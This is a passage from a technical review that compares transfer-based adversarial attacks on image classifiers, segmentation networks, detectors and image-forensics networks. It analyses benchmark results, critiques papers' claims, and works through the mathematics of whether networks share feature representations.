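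The teacher helped far more across datasets than across tasks. It lowered fine-grained accuracy by 15 points for CDA and 9 for LTP, another generator in the study, but never lowered the average segmentation or detection score by more than 1.4 points. Jeong and colleagues attribute the gains to features that follow the object more steadily through the generator. They measured how much the overlap between the features and the object varied from block to block. This variation fell for five of the six generators but rose from 2.59 to 2.98 for LTP, which gained more than most, so steadier features can't be the whole explanation.

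### Networks that detect edited images

Transfer can fail even between networks with the same task. Barni, Kallas and colleagues (2018), in *On the Transferability of Adversarial Examples Against CNN-Based Image Forensics*, attacked networks that detect edits to greyscale images. One task was to detect median filtering, which replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood, and the other was to detect resizing. The evidence for such edits lies in faint relations between neighbouring pixels and has little to do with the objects in the picture.

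They trained two small convolutional networks from scratch, one with three convolutional layers and one with nine, on photographs from either the RAISE or the VISION collection. The attacks were I-FGSM and JSMA, which makes large changes to very few pixels. In 26 of the 32 tests, at most 18% of the altered images fooled the target. The table gives the success rates for I-FGSM on the target, with average changes of about 0.3 and 2.5 per pixel on a scale of 0 to 255.

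| Difference between surrogate and target | Filtering, 0.3 | Filtering, 2.5 | Resizing, 0.3 | Resizing, 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training photographs (RAISE to VISION) | 4% | 84.5% | 4.9% | 69.2% |
| Training photographs (VISION to RAISE) | 7% | 94.2% | 0% | 0.2% |
| Architecture | 18.1% | 82.5% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Both | 0.8% | 79.6% | 0.2% | 0.4% |

Barni and colleagues conclude that attacks on these networks generally don't transfer. But for median filtering, the stronger changes transferred well in every case, even though they were far smaller than the budgets of 10 and 16 in the tests on other networks. For resizing, sharing an architecture and a task did not guarantee transfer. Images made on a network trained on RAISE often fooled the same architecture trained on VISION, but almost none transferred in the opposite direction.

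Another handicap was that the attacks stopped as soon as they fooled the surrogate. An image that has only just crossed the surrogate's class boundary may still be on the correct side of another network's slightly different boundary. In *Increased-confidence Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning Counter-Forensics*, Li, Tondi and colleagues (2020) continued each attack until the wrong class's logit exceeded the correct one's by a chosen margin. For transfer between architectures, this raised the success rate from 0–27% to 84–97% for median filtering and from 0–2% to 52–84% for resizing.

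Stronger attacks require larger changes to the image. In one median-filtering test, I-FGSM's success rose from 27.2% to 96.4%, while the typical change per pixel, calculated from the PSNR, rose from about 0.3 to 1.9. For resizing, the PSNR fell to about 30 decibels, a typical change of about 8, which is not small compared with the budgets in the other tests. Adding momentum to I-FGSM made almost no difference for median filtering.

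These studies tested only output-loss attacks, so they can't show how a feature-statistic objective would perform, but they are relevant to Haleta and colleagues' decision not to propose DA for such networks. Li and colleagues' results suggest that weak attacks caused much of the poor transfer. Attacks on resizing detectors still needed much larger changes than attacks on filtering detectors. Networks trained from scratch for a narrow task can therefore be harder to attack in this way, but how much harder depends on the task.

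## Feature objectives and output-loss attacks in a 2026 benchmark

Most of the comparisons so far come from papers that introduced one of the attacks, and each paper chose its own surrogate, settings and baselines. For example, the original averages for DR compare its 100-step runs with a mixture of 20-step and 100-step baseline runs. Wang and colleagues' February 2026 benchmark removes much of this variation by running more than a hundred transfer attacks on the same 1,000 images. The budget is 16, most attacks take ten steps, and the surrogate is usually a ResNet-50. The targets are three other convolutional networks (VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3), four vision transformers (ViT, PiT, Visformer and Swin) and five defences.

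The benchmark contains little direct evidence about DR. It includes a group of 17 attacks that replace the usual cross-entropy loss. Most of them use internal features, but none has a pure dispersion objective. DR is also absent from the accompanying review of attacks on other tasks, such as detection and segmentation. The benchmark can still show how other feature objectives compare with output losses under similar conditions.

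### Success on other networks

The table compares three kinds of attack. ILA takes an image that another attack has altered and pushes its features further from those of the clean image. FIA, P2FA and BFA weight features by their importance to the classifier's decision. DIM, L2T and OPS keep the output loss but compute its gradient on transformed versions of the image. L2T learns which transformations to combine, and OPS uses both random transformations and random perturbations.

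| Attack | Three convolutional networks | ViT | All four transformers | Five defences | All 12 targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 49.6% | 14.5% | 22.8% | 31.5% | 33.1% |
| ILA | 55.6% | 12.8% | 25.1% | 29.4% | 34.5% |
| FIA | 59.1% | 12.6% | 24.7% | 31.8% | 36.2% |
| P2FA | 93.2% | 43.7% | 69.5% | 48.8% | 66.8% |
| BFA | 90.4% | 52.7% | 73.5% | 52.3% | 68.9% |
| DIM | 64.8% | 27.5% | 40.5% | 38.1% | 45.6% |
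| L2T | 93.3% | 63.2% | 79.6% | 59.2% | 74.5% |
| OPS | 98.7% | 90.6% | 94.8% | 82.0% | 90.4% |

These averages leave out the surrogate, which the published averages include. Nearly every attack fools the surrogate, so including it raises the averages of weak attacks most. Without it, MI-FGSM's average falls from 38.3% to 33.1%, while OPS's falls only from 91.2% to 90.4%. Several published averages for the alternative objectives don't match the scores for the individual networks. For example, FIA's published average is 38.6%, but its 13 scores average 41.0%.

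ILA and FIA are only slightly better than MI-FGSM overall. They beat it by 6 to 10 points on the convolutional networks but do slightly worse on ViT. The older attack by Zhou and colleagues, which adds feature distances to the output loss, shows the same pattern more strongly, fooling VGG-16 and MobileNet-v2 on more than 93% of images but ViT on only 15%.

P2FA and BFA double MI-FGSM's average, so attacks with a feature objective can transfer well, even to transformers. But OPS beats both on every network, by 5 to 8 points on the convolutional networks and by more than 20 on the transformers. DIM, which dates from 2018, beats FIA by 9 points, although FIA beat DIM in FIA's original tests on Inception networks.

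### Computing cost and combinations

The attacks ran for the same number of steps but used different amounts of computation. MI-FGSM computes ten gradients per image, and FIA typically computes another 30 to set its weights. Attacks that transform the image can need far more because they may average the gradient over many copies at every step. In Luo and Ge's settings, Admix, which blends in other photographs, uses 15 copies per step, or 150 gradients in total. SSM, which adds noise to the image's frequencies, uses 20 copies per step, or 200 gradients. SSM averages 66.3% in the benchmark, about the same as P2FA.

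Wang and colleagues give no running times or gradient counts, though they recommend that future papers report them. OPS's lead may therefore reflect more computation as well as a better method. Wang and colleagues also warn that comparing attacks from different groups can mislead, because an attacker can combine them. A feature objective defines which quantity to change, and a transformation affects how the attacker estimates its gradient, so BFA could use OPS's transformations. The benchmark didn't test such combinations.

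Luo and Ge combined feature objectives with DIM, Admix and SSM, using Inception-v3 as the surrogate. Their own method, SAFER, still beat the best of the other feature attacks by about 3 to 4 points. NAA was the strongest of those other attacks on its own but did relatively badly when combined with changes to the surrogate's gradient, so an objective's rank can depend on what it is combined with.

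### How importance weighting works

FIA is the simplest example of importance weighting. It lowers a weighted sum of the activations, and each weight is the average derivative of the correct class's logit over randomly masked copies of the image.

For the toy map (4, 1, 1, 0), suppose that three masked copies give these derivatives:

| Copy | First activation | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
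| 1 | 0.9 | 0.4 | −0.3 | −0.1 |
| 2 | 0.7 | −0.5 | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.1 | −0.4 | −0.1 |
| Average | 0.8 | 0 | −0.3 | 0 |

The first activation supports the correct class in every copy, and the third always counts against it. The weights on the second and fourth change sign from copy to copy, so they cancel. The weighted sum starts at 0.8 × 4 − 0.3 × 1 = 2.9, and the attacker can lower it by reducing the first activation or raising the third. DR would raise the last three activations together and push hardest on the fourth, which has no consistent effect on the class.

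In the abstract of the original paper, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2021) report that FIA improved on the best attacks of the time by 9.5% against ordinary networks and 12.8% against defended ones. In the benchmark, the gain appears to depend heavily on how the attacker estimates the weights. RPA keeps FIA's objective but masks patches of several sizes instead of single pixels, which raises the average over the 12 targets from 36.2% to 57.3% and the score on ViT from 12.6% to 35.9%.

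BFA changes the weights further by computing them from the intermediate images that I-FGSM produces. It is designed to suppress features that matter only to the surrogate and strengthen those that other networks use. It also treats features that support the correct class separately from those that count against it. P2FA makes several changes directly to the features, guided by their importance, and then searches for pixels that produce the changed features. Wang and colleagues conclude that the key to transfer is finding and attacking the important features that networks share.

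This advantage doesn't extend to attacks that aim for a particular wrong class. In the benchmark's targeted tests, which allow 300 steps, BFA succeeded on 2.5% of images on average across the 12 targets. The logit loss of Zhao and colleagues reached 11.2%, and L2T reached 53.0%. CFM, which mixes features from other clean images into those of the altered image during the search, had the highest rate among the alternative objectives, at 32.4%.

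In Wang and colleagues' targeted-attack results, FFT, which strengthens features of the chosen class and weakens those of the original one, averaged 6.3%, about half as much as the logit loss. Their scores therefore don't support their claim that changing intermediate features consistently beats changing the logits in targeted attacks.

### Weights that include texture

Luo and Ge argue that FIA and similar methods miss some important features because masking mainly disturbs an image's content. Most of that content is in the image's low frequencies, the gradual changes in brightness and colour. Convolutional networks also rely on high frequencies, which carry edges and fine texture. In a preliminary test, Luo and Ge added noise only to high frequencies when computing the weights. This improved transfer to seven other networks, and the improvement grew as they disturbed a wider range of frequencies.

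SAFER therefore disturbs both kinds of information. It first divides the image into a five-by-five grid and gives each block a 10% chance of being replaced by a block from a photograph of another class. It then computes the strength of each frequency in the image, rotates this array by up to 45 degrees in either direction, and adds the result, scaled to 40%, to the original array. Converting the frequencies back produces an image with the same main content but altered texture. SAFER computes its weights from the gradients on 30 such images and otherwise follows FIA.

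The printed algorithm takes the weights from the gradient of the classification loss and then lowers the weighted sum, which would make the classifier more accurate. This is probably a notation error, since using the gradient of the correct class's logit, as FIA does, gives the intended direction.

With Inception-v3 as the surrogate and a budget of 16, the attacks had these success rates:

| Attack | Inception-v4 | ResNet-152 | VGG-16 | Five transformers, average | Eight defences, average |
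|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 42.4% | 33.0% | 39.6% | 16.9% | 18.5% |
| FIA | 83.3% | 72.4% | 71.4% | 42.2% | 33.2% |
| NAA | 82.9% | 74.7% | 70.1% | 46.7% | 39.0% |
| SAFER | 87.2% | 78.6% | 78.2% | 51.0% | 42.0% |

Rotating the frequencies matters more than swapping blocks. On seven target networks, three of them trained to resist attacks, the average success rate was 48.6% with block swapping alone, 60.8% with frequency rotation alone and 66.1% with both. Success also varied by layer, rising with depth through the early layers of Inception-v3 and dropping sharply in the deepest ones, much as it did for DR and DA in VGG-16.

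FIA beats MI-FGSM by 25 points on transformers in Luo and Ge's results but by only 2 in the benchmark. The most obvious difference between the two tests is the surrogate, which was ResNet-50 in the benchmark. Luo and Ge also adjusted FIA to the type of target, which an attacker who knows nothing about the target couldn't do. They masked 30% of the pixels for ordinary convolutional networks and 10% for transformers and defended networks.

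### Results against defences

The benchmark includes five defences. Adversarial training (AT) trains the network on altered images. Randomised smoothing (RS) classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes the most common answer. The other three try to clean the image before classifying it. HGD uses a denoiser that learns to restore the classifier's late features, NRP uses a separately trained purifying network, and DiffPure adds noise and then removes it with a diffusion model, a type of image generator.

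| Attack | AT | RS | HGD | NRP | DiffPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 39.7% | 26.2% | 5.9% | 42.3% | 8.7% |
| MI-FGSM | 40.6% | 27.4% | 17.9% | 58.5% | 13.3% |
| FIA | 41.1% | 28.0% | 19.2% | 58.4% | 12.1% |
| P2FA | 43.9% | 32.2% | 66.3% | 79.5% | 22.2% |
| BFA | 44.6% | 33.0% | 78.0% | 79.7% | 26.0% |
| OPS | 60.9% | 69.4% | 98.1% | 92.5% | 88.9% |

The scores for AT and RS are hard to interpret because the benchmark counts every misclassified image as a success and gives no error rates for clean images. I-FGSM hardly transfers to ordinary transformers, yet its success rate against AT is 39.7%, and other weak attacks score almost the same. Most of these successes are therefore probably mistakes that the network would have made without an attack. If I-FGSM's scores approximate the clean error rates, BFA adds only about 5 points against AT and 7 against RS, while OPS adds 21 and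 43.

Feature objectives do much better against the cleaning defences, especially HGD, where BFA scores 60 points higher than MI-FGSM even though HGD's denoiser learns to protect features, albeit those from late layers. DiffPure still stops most of the adversarial images made by BFA and P2FA, but few of those made by OPS.

Changing the surrogate can help more than changing the objective. DRA fine-tunes the surrogate so that its gradients follow the distribution of real images more closely. DRA scores 70.8% against AT and 85.7% against RS, higher than OPS on both.

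Scores for a defence don't carry over well between studies. FIA succeeded on 2.8% of images against NRP in Luo and Ge's tests, compared with 58.4% in the benchmark. The two studies probably placed different classifiers behind the purifier, and they used different surrogates.

### Whole-layer objectives that reach few channels

A feature attack can be strong without importance weighting. LTP trains a generator to maximise the unweighted squared distance from the clean features. In the benchmark it fooled ViT on 53.5% of images and averaged 73.0% across the same 12 targets, compared with 68.9% for BFA. Training on many photographs evidently gives an unweighted objective some of the benefit that weights give to a search on a single image.

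However, an unweighted objective doesn't necessarily disturb all features equally. Nakka and Alahi (2025), in *NAT*, examined an LTP generator trained on a 512-channel layer of VGG-16. The generator changed one channel a great deal and a handful moderately, but left about 424 largely unaffected. The eight most disturbed channels all responded to circular textures, and the generator added much the same circular pattern to every photograph. The attack would then depend on how strongly a target network responds to that pattern.

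The squared distance favors large changes in a few channels. Moving one channel by 10 units adds 100 to the objective, while moving ten channels by 1 unit each adds only 10. A generator that can move one channel a long way therefore gains little by spreading the change across many.

NAT instead trains a separate generator for each channel $j$, which maximises

$$\lVert f_k^j(x') - f_k^j(x) \rVert_2^2.$$

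Fully training a generator for each of the 512 channels would take too long, so Nakka and Alahi first train each one for 15 minutes on about 3% of ImageNet's training photographs, which takes 128 hours in total. They then rank the generators by how well they fool a DenseNet-121, fully train the best 40, and test the results with a perturbation budget of 10.

| Attack | 16 convolutional networks | Seven transformers |
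|---|---|---|
| Best whole-layer generator | 71.5% (LTP) | 18.9% (BIA) |
| NAT, top-ranked generator | 84.0% | 25.0% |
| NAT, best of 10 tries | 93.9% | 44.9% |
| NAT, best of 40 tries | 96.2% | 53.5% |

The first two rows allow one altered image per photograph. In the last two, the attacker tries images from several generators and succeeds if any one image fools the target. Different generators fool the target on different photographs, which supports the idea that channels hold distinct features and that networks share many of them. But the whole-layer attacks did not get these extra tries.

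It is less clear that NAT wins because whole-layer attacks are too narrow. With a single try, NAT targets one channel, which is narrower still, but it chooses among 512 candidates by testing them on another network. Nakka and Alahi report that NAT also beats the older generators when it chooses channels using VGG-16 alone, so access to a second network can't explain the whole gain. To separate the effect of targeting one channel from the effect of choosing among many candidates, they could have trained many whole-layer generators from different starting points and picked the best in the same way.

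Of the dispersion objectives, DA is more likely than DR to concentrate on a few channels. The standard deviation depends on squared differences from the mean, so DA can raise it by pushing a few channels very far. DR gains nothing more from an activation once it reaches the mean, so to flatten the whole map it has to reach every channel that varies. It still works first on the activations furthest from the mean, and a small pixel budget may stop it before it affects the others much.

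Neither DR nor SSP can distinguish channels that other networks share from channels that only the surrogate uses. Results from RPA and BFA suggest that this distinction is valuable when the attacker searches on one image at a time. But its absence can't fully explain DR's poor results on other datasets, because SSP doesn't make the distinction either and did much better there.

### A dispersion objective for vision transformers

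The closest relative of DR for vision transformers is FDAP. Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Transformers with Feature Diversity Adversarial Perturbation*, exploit a tendency that these networks already have. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and keeps a list of features, called a token, for each one. Attention mixes the tokens by taking weighted averages, so they tend to become more alike with depth. FDAP speeds this up. For $n$ tokens $z_1, \dots, z_n$ with mean $\bar z$, it lowers

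$$r(z) = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert z_i - \bar z \rVert_2^2}$$

in several middle layers at once, without using a label.

This measures spread, like the standard deviation in DR, but it only compares values of the same channel at different positions. Minimising DR's standard deviation also means removing differences between the channels' averages. This difference matters because FDAP attacks the output of layer normalisation, which already fixes the spread across channels within each token. For example, two tokens with normalised features of (1, −1) and (−1, 1) have an $r$ of 2. Changing the second token to (1, −1) brings $r$ to zero, but the standard deviation of all four values stays at 1.15. Apart from the effect of the layer's learned constants, DR would have nothing to reduce in this output.

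FDAP transferred well in Gao and colleagues' tests, which used a budget of 16. With ViT-L/16 as the surrogate, it fooled Mixer-B/16, a network with neither attention nor convolutions, on 64.6% of images, compared with 35.1% for MI-FGSM. PNA, an output-loss attack that ignores the gradient through attention, reached 52.4%. With three other surrogates, FDAP's lead over PNA on this target was less than 3 percentage points. FDAP's gain over MI-FGSM was smaller on ResNet-101, where FDAP succeeded on 30.9% of images and MI-FGSM on 24.2%.

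They also used the classifier DeiT-B to make adversarial images and tested them on networks for other tasks. The mAP of the detector DETR fell from 44.0 to 15.5, and the mIoU of the segmentation network SegFormer fell from 78.6 to 29.6. The average precision of ViTPose, which locates people's joints, fell from 75.5 to 43.7, and the relative error of a depth-estimation network rose from 0.089 to 0.120. This is clear evidence that an attack that reduces the spread between tokens can transfer across tasks. But the test included no other attack, so it can't show whether one using an output loss would have done as well.

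FDAP compares less favourably on classifiers in the 2026 benchmark. With ViT as the surrogate, it averaged 44.2% across the other 12 networks, ninth of the ten attacks designed for transformers. The best, LL2S, averaged 73.6%, and the benchmark's version of PNA, which also drops random patches of the perturbation, averaged 50.1%. The number of steps may have lowered FDAP's average. Gao and colleagues found that it needs more and larger steps than most attacks, and used 30 steps of about 3 units each. The benchmark's standard is ten steps of 1.6.

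## What these attacks assume about shared representations

Lu and colleagues expect DR to transfer because they think early layers extract similar low-level features in most vision networks. This similarity could mean at least three things. Two networks may learn similar feature detectors, such as edge and texture detectors. They may respond similarly to the same pixel change. Or their internal coordinates may match, so that channel 17, for example, detects the same pattern in both.

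One of these assumptions can hold without the others. Similar detectors can be in different channels, and detectors whose outputs match on photographs can give different outputs on an attacked image. For example, two filters might each take four neighbouring pixels as input, one with weights (2, 0, 0, −2) and the other with weights (1, 1, −1, −1). On an edge with pixel values (60, 60, 50, 50), both give 20. If an attacker changes the pixels to (61, 59, 51, 49), the first filter gives 24 but the second still gives 20.

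DR needs networks to respond alike to pixel changes. If the attacker takes a small step of size $\alpha$ against the gradient of the surrogate's standard deviation, the target's loss changes by about

$$\Delta J_{\text{target}} \approx -\alpha \, \nabla_x \text{Std}(f_k(x)) \cdot \nabla_x J_{\text{target}}(x, y).$$

The attack works if the pixel changes that lower the standard deviation of the surrogate's features also tend to raise the target's loss. This is more likely if the two networks have similar feature detectors. The networks don't need to arrange their channels the same way, because the attacker gives the target an image, not a feature map. The gradients of the surrogate's standard deviation and the target's loss both have one entry per pixel value, so they can still be multiplied together.

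### What the 2014 copying experiment tested

Papers on feature attacks often trace the idea of shared features to *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2014). The researchers split ImageNet's 1,000 classes at random into two halves, A and B, with about 645,000 images each, and trained an eight-layer convolutional network on each half. They then copied the first few layers of the A network into a new network, froze them, and trained the remaining layers on B. If the new network did as well as one trained entirely on B, the copied features were general enough for both halves.

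Copying one or two layers reduced accuracy almost not at all. Copying three reduced it slightly, and copying four to seven reduced it clearly more. Part of this loss came from separating neighbouring layers that had adapted to each other during training. When Yosinski and colleagues froze the B network's own lower layers and trained new upper layers on B, accuracy also fell, especially with four or five frozen layers, because the new layers couldn't relearn that adaptation. This effect dominated at layers three to five, while at layers six and seven most of the loss came from features being too specific to A. Features also transferred less well when A contained man-made objects and B natural ones.

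The layer-copying experiment by Yosinski and colleagues shows that a network's early features are useful for other classes. It can't show what separately trained networks have in common, because copying a layer gives both networks the same detectors in the same order. Yosinski and colleagues also note that networks trained on different datasets and tasks nearly all learn edge-like filters and colour blobs in the first layer. That observation covers only the first layer, whereas dispersion reduction (DR) usually attacks the seventh convolutional layer of VGG-16.

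Later papers have applied the result more broadly than the experiment supports. Zhang and colleagues cite it when they say that intermediate layers presumably extract general features that different models may share. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability for Hyperspectral Image Classification* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) credits Yosinski and colleagues with first proposing that features transfer between architectures, although the 2014 experiment used only one architecture. *Intermediate Level Adversarial Attack for Enhanced Transferability* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2018), which introduced the ILA attack, presents the idea as its own hypothesis that features are similar across networks up to some layer and then diverge, so an attacker should target the last layer before they diverge.

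### Two networks that compute the same function

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, show mathematically why it matters whether an attacker changes the pixels or the activations. Their first network computes $f(x) = w \cdot \phi(x)$, where $\phi(x)$ is a list of $H$ features and $w$ holds their weights. The second has features $Q^{-1}\phi(x)$ and weights $Q^T w$, where $Q$ is an invertible matrix, meaning a linear transformation that another matrix can undo. Its output is

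$$\tilde f(x) = (Q^T w) \cdot (Q^{-1}\phi(x)) = w \cdot \phi(x) = f(x).$$

The two outputs agree for every possible image, including every altered one, so any pixel change does exactly the same harm to both networks.

Suppose the attacker adds the same list of numbers $\delta$ directly to the features of each network. The first output changes by $w \cdot \delta$ and the second by $w \cdot Q\delta$. The two changes are equal for every $\delta$ only if $Q^T w = w$, which an arbitrary $Q$ generally does not satisfy.

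Suppose one network has the feature map (4, 1, 1, 0) and weights (1, 0, 0, 0), so its output is 4. A second network stores the same features in reverse order, as (0, 1, 1, 4), with weights (0, 0, 0, 1). Adding (−1, 0, 0, 0) to both feature maps lowers the first output to 3 but leaves the second at 4, because the second network gives its first feature no weight. A pixel change that lowers the feature with value 4 to 3 in one network also lowers it in the other, even though they store it in different positions.

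To estimate how much of the effect carries over, Gupta and colleagues let $Q$ be a random rotation, possibly combined with a reflection. The most damaging $\delta$ of a given length points along $w$ (or directly against it, to lower the output). The ratio of the second network's change to the first's is then

$$R = \frac{w \cdot Qw}{\lVert w \rVert_2^2}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[R] = 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\,|R| \approx \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi H}}.$$

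With 512 features, the expected size of the transferred effect is about 3.5% of the original, and half the time it has the wrong sign, so it helps the second network. Gupta and colleagues write that the size of the harm falls exponentially as the number of features grows, but their formula gives a much slower decline. Quadrupling the number of features only halves the expected size. The exponential decline is in the probability of a strong effect, which they bound by

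$$\Pr(|R| \ge t) \le 2e^{-(H-1)t^2/2}.$$

For 512 features, the chance that at least a fifth of the effect carries over is below 1 in 10,000.

### The same comparison with ten ResNet-18s

Gupta and colleagues then tested real networks, training ten ResNet-18 classifiers on CIFAR-10 to about 95% accuracy and changing only the random seed. They took 20 images of one class and searched for a single perturbation that would make a network assign all of them to another chosen class. They added the perturbation either to the pixels or to the activations at layer 1, 5, 7 or 9, then passed the result through the remaining layers. They searched on one, three, five or seven networks at a time.

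The pixel perturbations worked as well or nearly as well on the remaining networks as on those used in the search. The activation perturbations fooled the networks used in the search but had little or no effect on the others. Only those at layer 1 occasionally transferred in part, perhaps because the networks' features had not yet diverged much. Neither a larger budget nor more networks in the search improved transfer.

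Searching on seven networks didn't help, as the random-rotation model predicts. Suppose seven networks have weights that point in seven unrelated directions among 512 features. An attacker can add up these directions and rescale the total, which gives about 38% of the maximum effect on each of the seven networks. The expected effect on an eighth network is still only 3.5%, because its coordinate system is arbitrary too and can't be inferred from the other seven.

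The ten networks may have learned similar features even though the perturbation failed to transfer between them in this experiment. Networks that start from different random weights need not put the same detector in the same channel, and this difference in order alone could cause the failure. To check, one could match the networks' channels by their responses to ordinary photographs, reorder the perturbation accordingly, and test it again. If it then transferred, the networks would have similar detectors in different channels.

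The budgets, from 0.25 to 1.0, are also hard to compare between the two versions because one version measures them in units of activation and the other in units of pixel brightness. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, even the smallest budget is four times the usual budget of 16/255.

### Why DR can still transfer

Gupta and colleagues call an attack on the activations a "representation-space" attack. DR changes the pixels and only reads the activations, so it is not one. In the two-network model, DR therefore transfers perfectly for every invertible $Q$, as do DA, FIA and every output-loss attack. The objective affects which altered image the attack produces, but both networks respond to that image identically.

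The proof doesn't show that DR works on real networks, though, because it assumes that the two networks agree on every possible input. Separately trained classifiers agree mainly on ordinary photographs. If they agreed on every input, I-FGSM would also transfer perfectly, but it often fails on other networks.

ILA results show that a pixel change aimed at a hidden layer can transfer well. Huang and colleagues also used a ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10, allowed pixel changes of up to about 4 out of 255, and tested the altered images on three other architectures. The table compares accuracy after 20 steps of I-FGSM with accuracy after ten steps of I-FGSM followed by ten of ILA.

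| Attack | SENet-18 | DenseNet-121 | GoogLeNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 44.4% | 45.8% | 58.6% |
| ILA, first convolution | 34.7% | 36.9% | 44.5% |
| ILA, third residual stage | 27.4% | 27.4% | 36.1% |
| ILA, fourth residual stage | 42.4% | 43.2% | 57.0% |

ILA worked across architectures, while Gupta and colleagues' activation changes failed even between networks of the same design. The comparison is rough because ILA makes a separate perturbation for each image, and any wrong class counts as a success. ILA weakened sharply after the third stage, and DR and DA peaked at middle layers. Both results fit the idea that features diverge in deep layers. But ILA did worse at the first residual stage than at the first convolution, so its success didn't rise steadily with depth up to the third stage.

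Huang and colleagues also targeted 256 channels one at a time. Attacks on the channels whose activations varied most over the dataset transferred better to GoogLeNet. The researchers suggest that these channels carry more of the information that networks share. Another possible explanation is that an attacker can move a highly variable channel further within the same perturbation budget.

*A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (2021) tests more directly whether networks respond alike. It alters one image, with a budget of 16, until the surrogate represents it much like a second, unrelated image. It then measures the cosine similarity between the two images' features in another network, averaged over 9,900 pairs of images for each surrogate. The features being compared come from the same network, so the result doesn't depend on aligning coordinates between networks. A high similarity means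 the pixel change had much the same effect in both networks.

### Which statistics survive a change of coordinates

Lu and colleagues' explanation for DR requires more assumptions than the attack itself. They expect an image with low dispersion in one network to have fairly low dispersion in others, which is true only if the networks share this statistic. Gupta and colleagues don't discuss statistics, but the algebra of their two networks shows which statistics different choices of $Q$ would preserve.

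If $Q$ only reorders the channels, the toy map might become (0, 1, 4, 1). The mean, standard deviation and sum of squares don't depend on order, so they stay the same. Any two networks trained from different random seeds probably differ at least this much.

A rotation preserves the sum of squares but can change how much of it comes from the mean and how much from the standard deviation. The toy map has a sum of squares of 18, half from each. One rotation turns it into (3, 0, −3, 0), with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2.45. Another turns it into four activations of 2.12, with a standard deviation of zero. A rotation can therefore change the standard deviation to any value from zero up to a limit set by the sum of squares.

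This weakens the link between dispersion in one network and dispersion in another. If DR flattens the toy map to (1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5), the sum of squares halves to 9. Some rotations give both the clean and the flattened map a mean of zero. If such a rotation relates a second network to the surrogate, the attack would remove all of the dispersion in the surrogate but only 29% in the second network, where the standard deviation falls from 2.45 to 1.73. With hundreds of features, a random rotation usually comes close to this case because it leaves the mean near zero.

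A general $Q$ preserves none of the three statistics. Dividing the first activation by 4 and multiplying its weight by 4 leaves the output unchanged, but the toy map becomes (1, 1, 1, 0), and its standard deviation drops from 1.73 to 0.5. Such rescaling can occur in real networks, since a ReLU gives the same result whether positive scaling comes before or after it. Most rotations produce negative activations, which a layer that ends in a ReLU cannot have, so differences in channel scale are probably a bigger concern for DR than rotations. The channels with the largest activations dominate the standard deviation, and those activations may be large only because of how the surrogate happened to be trained. Batch normalisation reduces these differences but doesn't remove them, because each channel still has its own learned scale.

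The same algebra applies to the other objectives:

| Quantity | Attack | Survives reordering | Survives rotation | Survives any invertible $Q$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Fast Feature Fool | Yes | No | No |
| Standard deviation | DR, DA | Yes | In part | No |
| Norm | GD-UAP | Yes | Yes | No |
| Spread between positions | FDAP | Yes | Yes | No |
| Distance from clean features | SSP | Yes | Yes | No |
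| Cosine similarity to clean features | BIA | Yes | Yes | No |
| Importance-weighted sum | FIA | Yes | Yes | Yes |

FDAP's measure stays the same under a rotation of the features because it subtracts each channel's own mean before summing the squares. FIA's sum stays the same under any invertible linear transformation of the features because its weights are derivatives, which change in the opposite way to the features, as $w$ does in the proof.

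If a quantity is preserved from one network to the other, an attacker targeting it would make the same altered image on either network, apart from differences in the optimiser's steps. This stability may give SSP and BIA a small advantage over DR, and both transferred better in the tests on other datasets. But it can't be the main reason an attack is strong, because FIA has the most stable objective in the table and barely beat MI-FGSM in the 2026 benchmark. Lu and colleagues measured the fall in standard deviation only inside VGG-16, their surrogate. Measuring it in the target networks on the same images would show whether dispersion falls there too.

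### Measured similarity and transfer rates

If shared representations explain transfer, attacks should transfer better between networks with more similar features. A common measure is centred kernel alignment (CKA). For a set of images, let $K$ hold the dot products between the features of every pair of images in one network, and let $L$ hold those in the other, in each case after subtracting the mean features. Then

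$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\text{Tr}(KL)}{\sqrt{\text{Tr}(KK)\,\text{Tr}(LL)}},$$

where Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. If two images have features (1, 0) and (0, 1) in one network and (0, 1) and (1, 0) in the other, CKA is 1, the maximum, although each image's features are perpendicular between the networks. CKA thus ignores differences in coordinates that come from reordering or rotation. A score based on ordinary photographs also says little about how the networks respond to an attack.

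*The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (Klause and Bunzel, 2025) found no consistent correlation between CKA similarity and attack transfer among 20 convolutional classifiers under 14 attacks. The average similarity between networks was 0.45, and scores ranged only from 0.32 (VGG-11 with batch normalisation and DenseNet-201) to 0.57 (SqueezeNet and MNASNet), which would have made a correlation hard to detect. The earliest layers were the most alike, which supports the idea that networks have similar early detectors.

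They also trained a decision tree to predict transfer rates from the similarity scores and the number of layers in each network. For attacks that use no gradients, 74% of its predictions for untargeted attacks and 96% for targeted attacks were within one percentage point of the true rate. For gradient-based attacks, the group most relevant to DR, only about 3% were that close, and the tree's squared error was larger than if it had always predicted the average. Even the accurate predictions may have had little to do with similarity, because the gradient-free attacks had nearly the same success rate on every network, and the tree could have used the layer counts to identify each target and predict its usual rate.

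The transfer rates are unusual because targeted PGD succeeded 75% of the time and untargeted PGD only 46%, although a targeted attack is normally much harder. Klause and Bunzel may therefore have measured something different from the success rates in other studies.

CKA, like any symmetric measure of similarity, also gives the same score in both directions, so it cannot explain why attacks can transfer better one way than the other. Klause and Bunzel found that attacks made on small, simple networks such as AlexNet tended to transfer best, and that large networks such as RegNet-X-32GF were good targets but poor surrogates. Some of the networks that detect resized images showed the same kind of asymmetry.

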